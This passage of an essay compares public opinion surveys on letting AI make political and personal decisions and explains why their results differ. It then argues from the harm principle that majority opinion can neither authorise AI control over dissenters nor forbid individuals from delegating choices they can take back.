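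The two results are compatible. Someone who likes using AI may still expect it to cost people their jobs, and Pew let respondents say they felt both ways. Both organisations also found more worry in richer or Western countries, and Americans are among the most worried. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported by the survey firm SSRS, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told another pollster in October that AI was developing too fast. None of these questions was about whether AI should make decisions.

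People also disagree about who should control AI. The Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But in seven middle-income countries in the 2026 survey, the median was 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. Many people would therefore initially distrust an AI built or supervised by one of these powers, whatever its intentions.

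This makes answers about AI rule hard to interpret. People who reject it may be imagining an AI controlled by a company or a foreign government, and might feel differently about one that served only the public, while those who accept it may have forgotten that a real system would have an owner.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in wording probably explain much of why Britons liked the idea less in Pickering and colleagues' survey than in IE University's 2021 survey. IE University asked about giving only some of the seats to an algorithm that would work for the respondent's own interests. Pickering and colleagues asked about robots, didn't say whose interests they would serve, and left politicians no role in the decision. The surveys were also three years apart and used different scales, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the wording alone.

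The people who ran IE University's surveys attributed the results to distrust of politicians. In 2019 Diego Rubio cited growing mistrust of governments, TechCentral reports. Two years later Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the university's Center for the Governance of Change, cited a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

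Distrust of government does not seem to make people want to be governed by AI, which counts against this explanation. Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide, while in Britain trust in government made no significant difference. They also cite a German study by König, which found that people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics. Distrust could still raise support for AI in surveys that ask people to compare it with their representatives, because someone can rate AI higher simply by rating politicians very low.

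Most Europeans in 2021 also had to imagine the machine they were judging, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. They had therefore not seen it make mistakes. Pickering and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others in which people who saw an algorithm make even small errors tended to reject it, despite its good overall performance. Familiarity may also increase support. In both Britain and Japan, people who felt they knew how AI could help them were more willing to let it take political decisions. Using AI may have made them more favourable to it, or people who already liked AI may have learned to use it. Public opinion could therefore move a long way in either direction as people gain experience with these systems, and the present figures are a weak guide to what people would accept from a much more capable AI.

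### What a majority could authorise

If a future survey found that 80% of adults wanted an AI to decide which risks people may take, they could not consent for the other 20%, just as a majority could not in a vote for AI rule. The AI could restrict only the people who had asked it to, and leave everyone else free to choose their own risks.

Even the 80% would not have given the AI permission by telling a pollster their opinion. The sailor who asked the AI to lock her boat in bad weather chose the level of risk and the length of the delay. Agreeing in a survey that AI could make better decisions does not settle which decisions it would make, for how long, or how people could take them back. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* suggests that these terms matter to people, since participants were cautiously willing to let AI agents act for them as long as human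 judgement and ways to correct mistakes remained.

Majority opposition also doesn't justify stopping other people from using AI. Most Americans want AI to have no role in advising people about God, but that doesn't entitle them to stop a neighbour from asking it. If a competent adult wants an AI to choose her diet, savings plan or holidays, and she can take those decisions back, the harm principle protects that arrangement just as it protects the sailor's refusal to make one.
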